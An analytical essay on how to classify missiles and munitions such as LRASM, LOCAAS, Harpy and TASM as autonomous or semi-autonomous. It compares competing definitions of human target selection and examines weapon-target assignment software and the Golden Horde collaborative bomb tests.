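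Most of the features that make LRASM look advanced don't affect the result of this test. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that a weapon can avoid threats and change its route without changing who chose the target. A missile that uses automatic target recognition to make sure it hits only the ship a person chose is also still semi-autonomous, because recognizing the ship is part of carrying out the decision. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) applied the same reasoning to air-to-air missiles and torpedoes in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a guide for the delegates in Geneva.

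They reserve the word "decision" for people in their definitions, partly to avoid arguments about free will. They also wanted the definitions to show what is different from the operator's point of view, which is the choice the person makes or leaves open. Gubrud replied that machines do make decisions, from an engineering standpoint and as a matter of common sense. He said that some of these decisions are clear-cut and that machines must make others with uncertain data.

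He is right about ordinary usage, since engineers routinely talk this way. But Scharre and Horowitz could accept that the missile "decides" which radar echo is the cruiser, and their test would give the same answer, because it depends only on what the human decided. Calling it a decision wouldn't change the result under Gubrud's rule either, because that rule depends only on whether a person has to do anything more.

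Gubrud's better objection was that if it is enough for a human to nominate the target, even the Terminator, the killer robot in the film of that name, might be semi-autonomous. In the film it looks up its target's name in the phone book and kills other women who share it, which also shows how poorly a name can specify a target. Scharre and Horowitz could accept this objection too, because a weapon can be semi-autonomous without being acceptable. Their guide with Sayler sets separate conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained.

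LRASM weakens one of Scharre and Horowitz's arguments. They trusted homing munitions partly because these are useless without a known target. This limit applies less to a missile that can find a fleet from imprecise data, so a commander could get some use out of firing it at a vague report. LRASM then remains semi-autonomous mostly because its users intend to fire it only at ships they have chosen.

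### Three orders for the same missile

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports a group of four enemy warships, a cruiser and three smaller escorts. An operator 300 kilometers away knows the cruiser's name. The operator can tell an LRASM to hit that cruiser, the largest ship in the group, or any warship in the group. Nobody contacts the missile after launch.

| Order | What the software must settle | Scharre and Horowitz | Gubrud | If the missile hits an escort |
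|---|---|---|---|---|
| This named ship | Which of the four is the named ship | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | It has hit the wrong ship |
| The largest ship in this group | Which ships belong to the group, and which of them is largest | Semi-autonomous, if a person chose the group | Autonomous | It has hit the wrong ship |
| Any warship in this group | Which ships belong to the group, and which one to take | Semi-autonomous, if a person chose the group | Autonomous | It has followed the order |

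The two tests disagree about all three orders, and neither distinguishes one order from another. Gubrud's rule gives the same answer each time because no person acts after launch. Scharre and Horowitz's test gives the opposite answer each time because either a specific group or a single ship satisfies it.

When the operator names a ship, that choice almost entirely determines which ship the missile targets. Had the operator named one of the escorts, the missile would have targeted that escort. The software can make a mistake, but it adds no selection criteria of its own. The operator's choice settles the target only if the description singles out one ship. If the group had two cruisers of the same class and the missile could recognize only the class, the order would in practice cover either cruiser, even if the operator had named one of them.

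If the operator has seen the report and knows that the cruiser is the largest ship, "the largest ship" may be just another way of naming the cruiser. But if an aircraft carrier joins the group while the missile is in the air, the carrier becomes the largest ship. A missile that follows the order literally will then hit a ship that no person selected, because the operator meant the cruiser and didn't know about the carrier. The order is also less specific if the operator never knew which ship was largest. The operator has then given only a priority rule, and the missile uses its sensors to find the ship that fits it.

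If the operator orders the missile to attack "any warship," that choice explains why the missile attacked this group but not why it sank one ship rather than another. This is also the order the missile is least likely to get wrong, because hitting any of four ships counts as a success. A good record of hits would therefore not show that people were choosing the ships.

The tests agree in two other cases. If the order is "any warship you can find in this sea," no person has chosen a ship or a group, and both tests classify the missile as autonomous. If the missile sends back a picture and waits for an operator to choose the ship, both classify it as not autonomous. LRASM has a data link, so something like this may be possible when the link works, but the Navy values the missile partly because it can operate without one.

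Gubrud's rule is close to asking who makes the last choice before impact. That question is useful because only the last choice is made with fresh information about where the ships are and what they look like. But the last choice can be trivial. If the order is to hit the cruiser, and the missile has one cruiser and three much smaller ships in view, recognizing the cruiser adds little to what the operator chose. Scharre and Horowitz's account fits that case better, while Gubrud's better fits an order to hit "any warship in this group," where calling the target human-selected hides the missile's real choice among four crews.

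### Most guided missiles would be autonomous

The obvious objection to Gubrud's rule is that it covers far too much. Almost any missile that locks on after launch completes its attack without further human intervention, and so does a bomb that flies to a set of coordinates. According to CNAS (2021), the US has had weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accused critics of autonomous weapons, as a group, of relying on an overly broad definition. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Gubrud belonged, proposed standards for human control. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that, applied strictly, those standards would ban kinds of weapons that go back to the catapult.

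Gubrud accepts that many existing weapons are autonomous under his rule and denies that this is a problem. Scharre and Horowitz had argued that if the German Wren torpedo was autonomous, the whole debate was a fuss about nothing. He answered that the fuss is about the future. A treaty could define autonomous weapons broadly and then list the classes that it permits. The simplest way would be to exempt everything that already exists, like a rule of "No guns allowed, except for antiques." He preferred to describe each permitted class and set limits on it:

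- The treaty could leave out landmines and missiles that guide themselves to coordinates, because other treaties have addressed them.
- Automated defenses against incoming munitions could stay, with human supervision, limited range and no automatic return fire.
- Nearly autonomous weapons would need an accountable operator to act whenever there is a choice between targets, or a judgment that sensor data show the ship someone selected earlier. An encrypted record could help to verify this.
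- LRASM and the canceled Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small missile that would have searched for targets such as tanks, would be banned outright. If governments permitted any such weapons, strict limits would apply.

He would also ban any autonomous system from seeking generic classes of target or setting priorities according to the situation. These two bans nearly separate the three orders, since orders to attack "the largest ship" or "any warship" leave the missile to rank or choose among ships, while an order to attack the named ship need not.

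Rules often define a category broadly and then exempt parts of it. The US directive, for example, counts automated defenses as autonomous weapons but exempts many of them from senior review. So the breadth of Gubrud's definition is not a strong objection by itself. The problem is that his sample list of exemptions doesn't include ordinary homing missiles. An exemption for them would have to cover a short-range shot at a lone ship but not an LRASM searching through a fleet, which is the same distinction he accused the Pentagon of failing to make.

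A list could at least draw the line using measurable limits, such as how long a seeker may search, over what area, and whether the software may choose among several objects. Outsiders could check some of these more easily than an operator's intent, but they would have to keep checking. Bahtic (2026) reports in *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* that BAE Systems, which makes LRASM's radio-frequency sensor, recently improved it with new software and no change to the hardware. A similar update could give an exempt missile a new way of choosing targets without changing its appearance.

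The US approach also drifts. In 2025, Horowitz described a semi-autonomous weapon as "something like the precision-guided weapons of today." This is fine as a quick explanation, but the weapons of today keep changing. When Gubrud proposed to ban LRASM, its planned deployment was still three years away. The US Navy now has 500 of them, and a treaty that exempted existing weapons would exempt LRASM.

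## Weapons sent to search an area for a class of target

The Navy intends its crews to fire LRASM at ships that someone has already found. Militaries have also built weapons to search for targets whose position is unknown or only roughly known. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes these weapons as aimed at a target area instead of a predefined target. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who wrote the CNAS paper, calls them "bounded search weapons."

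The operator of an American LOCAAS or an Israeli Harpy specifies a kind of target and an area to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) is a harder case because its crew would have fired it at one particular ship.

### LOCAAS and the hidden missile launchers

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews drove missile launchers out of hiding, fired, and quickly hid again. Coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, probably four times as many as Iraq owned. Researchers later couldn't confirm any of these kills beyond reasonable doubt, according to Barry Watts's 2007 study for CSBA, a Washington defense think tank. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition, was meant to find such launchers by itself.

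The operator would have specified a search area and the kinds of target to attack. The search would then have gone like this:

1. An aircraft releases the munition, which flies as far as 70 miles to the search area.
2. It follows a preprogrammed pattern over an area of up to 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometers).
3. A laser sensor scans the ground, and software compares each object with a library of target signatures. The program's intended targets included missile launchers, air defense vehicles and armored vehicles.
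4. If an object matches, the munition attacks it. If nothing matches, the munition keeps searching until it runs out of fuel.

The library limits what kind of thing the munition may hit, but nobody has picked out a particular launcher, and there may not be one in the area. The size of the area depended partly on fuel, and Work notes that LOCAAS could search more ground when the area was closer to the launch point. The design goal was 50 square kilometers per munition, and a briefing slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists a planned load of 16 munitions per fighter. One pilot could therefore have had 800 square kilometers searched without knowing of any specific target there.

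The US never fielded LOCAAS, and accounts of the reasons differ. Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link to an operator could have reduced that risk, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam. Work also quotes the time limit in Directive 3000.09. That limit can't have been a reason, because SIPRI dates the end of the program to 2007 and the directive came out in 2012.

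CSBA published its study when the Air Force seemed ready to let the program lapse. The study attributed this to a "cultural disinclination" to let software decide what to attack, even if the search covered only 50 square kilometers. The target recognition software had done surprisingly well in tests. The estimated price had risen from $33,000 to about $75,000 per munition, still far less than a cruise missile. The Air Force had insisted on a data link, although the program was meant to produce a munition that could work alone. In October 2005 Lockheed Martin tested a version with an operator in the loop and redirected it in flight, according to Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005).

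SIPRI mentions technical problems and cost as well as controversy over autonomous targeting, and reports that the Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. But SIPRI and Work both cite the CSBA study, so the three accounts are not independent.

Whether the generals were prejudiced or sensibly cautious depends on how often the software would have attacked the wrong vehicle. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target. The chance of at least one mistake is about 5% if it scans 500 civilian vehicles, and about 18% if it searches four times the area and scans 2,000. The risk rises even though the software's error rate stays the same, which supports Work's point about larger areas.

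### Harpy and the radars it waits for

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used anti-radar missiles and decoy drones against air defenses with great success. The Harpy is in effect a slow cruise missile that attacks radars. Its operators give it an area and a route. When it arrives, it switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, flies a search pattern, and dives into any radar that meets its criteria.

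The Harpy's target description therefore consists of radar signals, whereas LOCAAS would have compared the shapes of vehicles. SIPRI explains that such a weapon may also have priority rules, under which it moves on to secondary targets if it can't find the kind of radar it is supposed to attack first. These rules let an operator rank classes of radar in advance, but not choose an individual radar.

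Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM has a range of 90 kilometers and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known radar or it will probably be wasted. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometers and a top speed of 185 kilometers an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long as HARM.

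The extra time matters even if the search area stays the same, because a radar crew that was silent at launch may start transmitting later. Suppose radars that nobody knew about switch on in the area at random, on average once every three hours. The chance that at least one switches on is about 2.5% during a HARM's flight and 59% during the Harpy's 2.7 hours. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for nine hours, which raises the chance to 95%. The long search makes the weapon useful, since a crew can't protect its radar just by turning it off for a few minutes. It also means the Harpy may hit a radar that no one could have chosen at launch.

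Unlike LOCAAS, the Harpy went into service, and Israel exported it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. In 2017 SIPRI identified only four operational loitering weapons that could find and attack targets without help after launch. All were Israeli, and three belonged to the Harpy family. However, Bode and Watts (2023) caution in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it is unclear whether any military has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode.

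The Harpy NG and another successor, the Harop, can also work with an operator who watches through a camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way against Armenian forces in 2016, and one target was a bus full of volunteers, which a weapon that homes in on radar signals would not have detected. The Harops that Israel has used against air defenses in Syria may have picked their own targets, according to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and the New Laws of War*.

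### TASM and the search for one ship

The US Navy put TASM on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, to attack Soviet ships far beyond the horizon. Satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction finders supplied the target's position. The Navy eventually cut the time a sighting took to reach the firing ship to less than an hour in most cases, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history blog.

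The crew fired the missile along a bearing toward the ship, with an estimate of the ship's distance. If the missile didn't detect a target at the end of that flight, it searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. It followed a winding path, listened for enemy radar signals, and used its own radar to lock on to what it found, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The search used enough fuel to cut the useful range from 450 nautical miles to about 250 (about 460 kilometers).

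TASM had little to help it recognize the ship that the launching crew had chosen. Its radar seeker was similar to the Harpoon's. A separate receiver could detect signals typical of the intended target's radars, but only if the ship was transmitting. Naval Gazing mentions reports that the designers had permanently set this receiver to a radar on one class of Soviet helicopter carrier, a class of two ships. If so, the receiver could not have helped the missile find any other kind of ship.

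A missile flying at 250 meters per second takes 30 minutes to travel 450 kilometers. In that time, a target ship moving at 15 meters per second could travel up to 27 kilometers, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,290 square kilometers. If there is on average one other ship per 1,000 square kilometers, there is about a 90% chance that the circle contains at least one of them. A missile that locked on to a ship in the circle at random would hit the intended target only about 39% of the time.

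That assumes the crew knew exactly where the ship was at launch. If the sighting was already an hour old, the circle grows to about 20,600 square kilometers and contains 21 other ships on average. The chance of hitting the intended ship falls to about 5%.

A simulation in the 1980s gave results between these two figures. Of 139 missiles, 17 (12%) hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The Navy's goal was for 90% to hit the intended ship. Among the 78 missiles that hit anything, 22% hit the ship the crew had chosen. A missile that picked at random would do about as well if there were four or five other ships in the area on average.

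If the officers had instead chosen an enemy formation that included all 53 of the other enemy ships hit, 70 of the 78 hits, or 90%, would have been on the selected target. TASM was much better suited to attacking a chosen group of ships than a single chosen ship, though the eight hits on neutral ships would have been mistakes either way.

The Navy never used TASM in combat, and after the Cold War it converted its stock into land-attack missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the fleet could not yet find and identify ships several hundred miles away. Some people also argued that the Navy's anti-ship seekers were ill-suited to waters where enemy and civilian ships mixed. CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* calls such arguments ill-conceived, because even a TASM fired at part of its range would have reached much farther than the Harpoon.

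The crew's intention to hit one ship still matters after the search begins. It is why sinking a neighboring ship would be a mistake, and it bears on whether the officer acted properly. But an intention selects the target only if it affects what the missile hits. Suppose two similar warships are ten kilometers apart, the officer chooses the northern one, and the missile searches a circle that contains both. If the officer had chosen the southern one, the circle would have moved a little but still contained both ships, and the missile might well have hit the same one. The officer has selected a ship in the sense of deciding to attack it, but the missile's search determines which ship is hit.

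Scharre remarks that TASM would have been a homing missile instead of a wide-area search weapon if Navy ships had had a good way to direct it to its target. The hardware could have stayed the same. A radar signal that only the chosen ship gave off would also have preserved the officer's choice, even in a large search circle.

### Choosing before or after activation

Work's test classifies a weapon by whether a person chooses the target before activating it or the weapon selects the target afterward. The test works well for LOCAAS and the Harpy. Both are autonomous, because nobody has chosen a particular launcher or radar at launch, and the weapon selects any individual target afterward. The operator does choose an area and a list of target types beforehand, but this doesn't change the result, because under the US directive a class of target doesn't count as a specific target group.

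TASM, by contrast, would be semi-autonomous under a literal reading of the test, because the crew chose a ship before firing the missile. Yet Work lists TASM with LOCAAS as an autonomous weapon, and Scharre and Horowitz group it with loitering munitions, which they describe as launched into a general area without a specific target.

Neither the test nor the directive's definition of a specific target group mentions location. This counts against one possible defense of the classification, which is that Work describes bounded search weapons as hunting "imprecisely located groups or classes of targets," so a person who knows only roughly where a ship is hasn't chosen it in the sense that counts. It would also be odd to say that an officer who has followed a cruiser for a week stops having chosen it when the latest report is half an hour late.

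It makes more sense to keep the order of events as the first condition and add a second, that the person's choice must still control which object the weapon attacks. TASM meets the first condition but usually fails the second. An AIM-120 fired at a lone aircraft meets both. LOCAAS and the Harpy, when used as intended, fail the first, so the second doesn't apply.

With this addition, the result can vary from shot to shot. A TASM fired from 50 kilometers away at a ship in an empty sea would have hit the ship its crew chose, but one fired at the edge of its range toward a shipping lane might have hit almost any ship there. This is a problem for officials, who have to classify the missile before anyone fires it, but they could classify it by the least favorable conditions in which they intend crews to use it. For TASM, those conditions were a long flight followed by a search, so Work's label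 is right even though the test doesn't produce it.

### When an order against a class is a human decision

The best case for treating an order against a class of target as human control is a hypothetical from Horowitz. A commander sends a future version of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, into an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. The Pentagon has tested their software and found that it can recognize these bombers accurately. The aircraft identify bombers and fire missiles at them without further human approval.

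Suppose the commander also limits the mission to a box 50 kilometers wide for 20 minutes. There are no civilian flights in the box, the enemy uses it only for bombing raids, and the commander expects three bombers. The commander would approve the attack on each one if asked, but asking would take time and, with communications jammed, might be impossible. The commander has considered what will be attacked, where and when, and wants every bomber in the box destroyed, so nothing seems to be missing from the decision.

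Work's paper supports this view. One principle it proposes is that a weapon's selection of a target meets the standard of appropriate human judgment when it is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Another requires the person to know enough about the weapon, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. The commander in this example could satisfy both principles.

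An order to attack a class of target can be very safe in the right location. CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine, lay on the deep ocean floor and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Work considers the risk of hitting the wrong target extremely low, even though the mine could select its target long after it was laid.

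But Work describes CAPTOR as a weapon that selects its own targets, and Horowitz doesn't call the uncrewed aircraft semi-autonomous. Horowitz uses the bomber example, like the one about the missile with an AI seeker, to illustrate human judgment. The term here means an informed human decision before the use of force, with a commander who is responsible for the result. A commander can make such a decision without selecting any particular bomber.

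The distinction matters in practice when one bomber differs from the rest, for example because its crew is trying to defect. A commander who would otherwise have approved all three targets might have refused that one, but never heard about it. This is unlikely in a small box over 20 minutes, which is a good reason to permit the mission. But it doesn't mean that the commander chose the three bombers, since the same order would have covered five if five had flown into the box.

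Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well without making people less accountable. This is a sensible guide to where such weapons are acceptable, but a clean battlefield alone doesn't determine whether a person selected the target.

### Shrinking the area and the time

The table gives the chance that a search area contains at least one matching object besides the one the operator wants to hit, again assuming that the other objects are scattered at random.

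| Search area | One other match per 1,000 km² | One other match per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|
| 2,290 km² (TASM after a 450-km flight) | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 160 km² (LOCAAS, in Work's account) | 15% | 80% |
| 50 km² (the LOCAAS design goal) | 5% | 39% |
| 5 km² | 0.5% | 5% |

A moving target limits how far the operator can shrink the area. To keep the chance that the area contains another ship below 5% at the lower density, the area must be smaller than about 51 square kilometers. A ship moving at 15 meters per second from the center of a circle that size could leave it in about four and a half minutes. A TASM that flew for 30 minutes without updates could not have met that limit.

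A smaller search area limits the damage, but an order against a class of target isn't specific even if the area contains only one match. An operator could send a LOCAAS to search a single square kilometer of forest on a hunch that a launcher is there. If there happens to be exactly one, the munition will hit it, but the operator didn't know it existed and so can't have decided to attack it.

The answer changes if the operator knows about the launcher. Suppose a surveillance drone has watched a launcher drive into the forest, nothing else has gone in for a day, and the drone is still watching the only road. The operator sends a LOCAAS to search that square kilometer for the next five minutes. The munition has the same library and the same kind of search pattern as before, and it is still instructed to attack any launcher it finds. But a person has now decided to destroy a particular launcher,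 and only that one fits the description and is inside the search area. This makes the order specific, for the same reason that the US counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if its target is the only one in the acquisition basket.

The time limit matters as much as the border. If the LOCAAS could wait in the area for several hours, the first launcher might leave and another might arrive. Suppose an operator sends a Harpy to search a small circle around a radar that has been transmitting all morning. If the search lasts only five minutes, this is much like firing a HARM. If it lasts nine hours, the Harpy might attack a replacement radar that arrived in the afternoon.

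An order to attack a class of target can become specific, but only if a person knows of a particular target, decides to attack it, and has good reason to believe that nothing else matching the description is in the area or will enter it before the search ends. There is no natural cutoff for how good that reason must be. A military could set one, such as at most a 5% chance of another match, but its estimate of that chance would depend on how well it knew the area.

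Bode and Watts recommend legal controls on how long and over what area such weapons may search. Those limits would reduce the number of unintended targets a weapon could reach, and outsiders could use flight records to check compliance. But the limits wouldn't establish who selected the target. The records from the forest would show the same square kilometer and five minutes whether the operator had watched a launcher drive in or had only guessed that one was there.

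## Software that assigns weapons among targets a person has approved

An operator can approve every target on a list without knowing which ones the weapons will hit. If a unit has approved 30 vehicles but has only 20 missiles, somebody has to decide which missile goes to which vehicle and which vehicles to leave alone. Military analysts call this weapon-target assignment, and software can do it much faster than people. Unlike a LOCAAS, which would have attacked launchers that nobody knew about, assignment software chooses only among targets that a person has already approved, as long as nobody lets it change the list.

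### The assignment formula

The problem comes from operations research, the use of mathematics to plan operations, which grew out of military work in the Second World War. The American economist Alan Manne published an early version in 1958. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard form, which is to minimize

Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^(*x*ᵢⱼ)

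- *i* stands for a weapon and *j* for a target.
- *V*ⱼ is the value of target *j*, a number for how much it matters to destroy it.
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon *i* destroys target *j* if the plan sends it there.
- *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon *i* at target *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon goes to exactly one target.

Πᵢ means multiplying over all the weapons. A weapon that goes elsewhere contributes a factor of 1, so the product is the chance that every weapon sent at target *j* fails. Multiplying this by the target's value gives the value expected to survive, and Σⱼ adds these values over all the targets. The best plan has the lowest total. The formula assumes that weapons fail independently, so it underestimates the surviving value if one smoke screen could defeat them all.

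This version does not require the plan to assign a weapon to every target. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), which treats the same problem as maximizing expected damage, explicitly allows for targets that get no weapon and so escape attack.

### Three approved vehicles and three missiles

Suppose an operator has looked at pictures of three enemy vehicles and approved an attack on each of them. The list gives a missile launcher a value of 10, a tank 6 and a supply truck 3. The unit has three identical missiles, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying the vehicle it attacks. These are the five best plans:

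| Missiles at the launcher, tank and truck | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.5 + 3 + 3 = 8.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 + 3 + 1.5 = 9.5 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 5 + 1.5 + 3 = 9.5 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2.5 + 6 + 1.5 = 10 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1.25 + 6 + 3 = 10.25 |

The best plan sends two missiles at the launcher and one at the tank. The truck escapes, although the operator approved it too.

This happens because a first missile removes half of a vehicle's value on average, while a second removes only a quarter. A second missile at the launcher therefore removes 2.5, more than the 1.5 a first missile at the truck would remove. The truck gets a missile only if its value is above 5. If somebody had typed 5.5 instead of 3 for the truck's value, the best plan would send one missile at each vehicle.

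Inputs other than the truck's value can also determine whether it is attacked. If each missile has a 0.8 chance of success, a second missile at the launcher removes only 1.6 of expected target value, while a first missile at the truck removes 2.4. The best plan is then to attack the truck, even though its value is still 3. Better test results for the missile could therefore lead the software to assign one to the truck, endangering its driver.

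If the unit has a fourth missile with a 0.5 chance, the software can send it at the tank or the truck, and either choice leaves a total of 7. The software has to break the tie, perhaps by the order in which somebody entered the vehicles.

A programmer's assumption can also affect which targets are attacked. To solve large cases, Pytlak and colleagues present another version of the problem that assumes every target is assigned at least one weapon. With three vehicles and three missiles, the software must then send one missile at each vehicle, so it attacks the truck whatever its value.

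### Why large cases are hard to compute

With three weapons and three targets there are only 27 possible plans, and a computer can check them all. With ten of each there are 10 billion, and with 200 of each the number of plans has 461 digits.

If the weapons are identical, the software can take a shortcut and assign them one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most value. If they differ, this can produce a much worse assignment. Suppose a bunker and a ship are each worth 10. Missile A has a 0.9 chance of destroying the bunker and 0.8 of destroying the ship, while missile B has a 0.8 chance against the bunker but only 0.1 against the ship. Choosing the best single shot first sends A to the bunker and leaves B for the ship, for an expected surviving value of 10. Swapping the missiles reduces it to 4.

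Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, as *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) recounts. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. According to Pytlak and colleagues, solving the standard version with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, which is too long for most battles.

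Exact methods often start by solving an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a weapon, such as half a missile at each of two tanks. No real plan can do better than the best plan for this version, so the software can use it as a limit to discard groups of plans without checking each one. For this problem, the limit is too loose to discard many. Newer methods treat each possible package of weapons against a target as a single item, start with a few packages, and add another only if it would improve the plan. These methods can solve cases with more than 10,000 weapons and targets, at least if all the targets are known at the start.

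Many programs use heuristics instead, which find a good plan without proving that it's the best one. In the three-vehicle example, a program that stopped at a total of 9.5 would be about 12% above the minimum. Two different plans have that total, and only one of them attacks the truck. Two units with the same list and values could therefore spare different vehicles because they use different software.

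An operator can check a three-vehicle plan in a minute. Nobody could check by hand whether a plan for 10,000 targets is the best one, but confirming that every target in it is on the approved list would still be easy.

### Whether assigning weapons counts as selecting targets

The best argument that the software doesn't select targets is that a person has approved every vehicle it could attack. Suppose an operator approves a launcher, a tank and a truck, and the missiles destroy the launcher and the tank. The operator can explain why each of those two was a target. The software could only leave approved vehicles out, and leaving out the truck did not harm its driver.

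US policy treats targets assigned this way as human-selected. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes "prioritizing selected targets" among the tasks a machine may perform in a semi-autonomous weapon. CNAS defends the CBU-105 on similar grounds, since a person has approved the group of vehicles that its skeets attack. The case for the assignment software is stronger because the operator has looked at each vehicle, not only the column.

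By contrast, Gubrud's proposed treaty rules would leave "any choice between possible targets" to an accountable operator, so a person would have to decide whether to fire the last missile at the truck or the launcher.

The example shows why somebody might want that. The operator approves the same three vehicles whether the truck's value is 3 or 5.5, but the software attacks the truck in only one of those cases, so the approval can't explain why the driver lived or died. The directive's use of "prioritizing" is also ambiguous. The ranking only determines the order of attack when there are enough weapons for every target, but it determines who is attacked at all when there are too few.

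NATO staffs treat approval and the choice to attack as separate steps. Ekelhof explains that a target's place on NATO's joint target list doesn't mean anyone has selected it for engagement. Even after approving the shorter, prioritized list, the commander has to confirm the priorities and decide which forces and weapons to use. This supports Gubrud's view that approving a target leaves an important choice open. But software already helps with that choice. For example, the Capability Analysis Tool estimates how effective most conventional weapons would be against a target, which is the kind of number that goes into the formula as *p*.

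Whether a person has ranked the vehicles depends on where the values come from. If the commander chose 10, 6 and 3 for this attack, knowing there were only three missiles, the software has worked out the assignment that follows from the commander's own preferences. The commander could review and change the plan before launch. If the software estimated the values from sensor data, no person has ranked the vehicles.

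Pytlak and colleagues describe air defense systems in which software judges how dangerous each incoming aircraft or missile is from its type, path and distance from the defended site. If there are more attackers than the defense can handle, another step picks the most dangerous ones. The researchers call that step "Target Selection" and treat weapon assignment as a separate task that follows it. But their terms fit the three-vehicle case badly, because the assignment formula itself leaves out the truck.

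It makes most sense to say that the operator selected all three vehicles and the software then chose two of them to attack. That meets the US test for a semi-autonomous weapon, but it doesn't meet Gubrud's unless the operator sees the plan and approves sparing the truck.

### Replacing, reassigning and adding targets

The software discussed so far makes one plan before launch. Air defense crews often use a method called "shoot-look-shoot," in which they fire, check the result and then decide where to fire next.

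Suppose the unit with three missiles does this, firing one at a time. The best rule is to fire each missile at the most valuable vehicle still intact. Expected surviving value falls from 8.5 to about 6.9, because the unit no longer wastes missiles on a launcher it has already destroyed. The truck now has a 25% chance of being attacked, since the software sends the last missile at it only if the first two destroyed the launcher and the tank. Neither the operator nor the software can determine whether that will happen before the attack starts.

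The software is still choosing among approved vehicles, but it must also determine whether each one has been destroyed. If smoke hides the launcher and the software wrongly counts it as destroyed, the next missile goes to the tank. Waiting for results also adds time between the operator's approval and each later shot, and by the third shot the truck may have stopped next to a clinic.

Reassigning a missile that is already in the air is riskier. In Ekelhof's account, NATO staff estimate harm to civilians mainly when they match weapons to targets, because the harm depends on the weapon as well as the target. An operator might approve a small missile against a truck parked near houses, and a much larger one against a launcher in an open field. If the larger missile's software detects that the launcher is gone and redirects the missile to the truck, the truck is an approved target, but nobody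 approved that missile for it. A list of permitted pairs of weapons and targets would prevent this, and the formula can easily exclude all other pairs.

The biggest change comes when the software may add targets. Suppose a command vehicle worth 8 drives into view just before launch, and the software recognizes its type and adds it to the list. The best plan is now to fire one missile each at the launcher, the command vehicle and the tank. One missile will therefore attack a vehicle that no person approved. The addition also affects a target that the operator did approve, because the launcher now gets one missile fewer and its chance of being destroyed falls from 75% to 50%.

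Under the US directive, a weapon is autonomous if its software can add the command vehicle to the target list and send a missile at it. The weapon can stay semi-autonomous if an operator must approve the vehicle first. This distinction is awkward for designers because planning software is increasingly built to handle new targets. Pytlak and colleagues assume that targets appear at random over time. Their program plans a limited period ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again with any new targets included. This is sensible for air defense, where anything flying toward the defended site may need a response within seconds. A military that reused the program for attacks on vehicles would need to change how targets get onto the list, even if it kept the rest of the mathematics.

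### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force's Golden Horde program tested bombs that share information and divide targets among themselves after release. It fitted Small Diameter Bombs, which are guided bombs, with a radio, a seeker that detects GPS jammers, and a processor with algorithms for coordinating the bombs.

On December 15, 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which made contact with each other and detected a jammer. The jammer wasn't the highest-priority target under the rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded beforehand. The bombs then identified the two targets that ranked highest. Because of a mistake in loading the software, the new guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both hit a preset fallback location, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021).

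The next test, on February 19, 2021, went better. Four bombs identified a "pop-up" target, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021). On May 25, two F-16s released six bombs over New Mexico. A ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target mid-flight, and two of them made a synchronized attack on a single location, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Small Diameter Bombs Collaborate in Golden Horde Test* adds that the bombs changed their targets in flight.

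The laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules of engagement and use only an approved list of "plays." A play is a behavior that a group of bombs can switch on or off under certain conditions.

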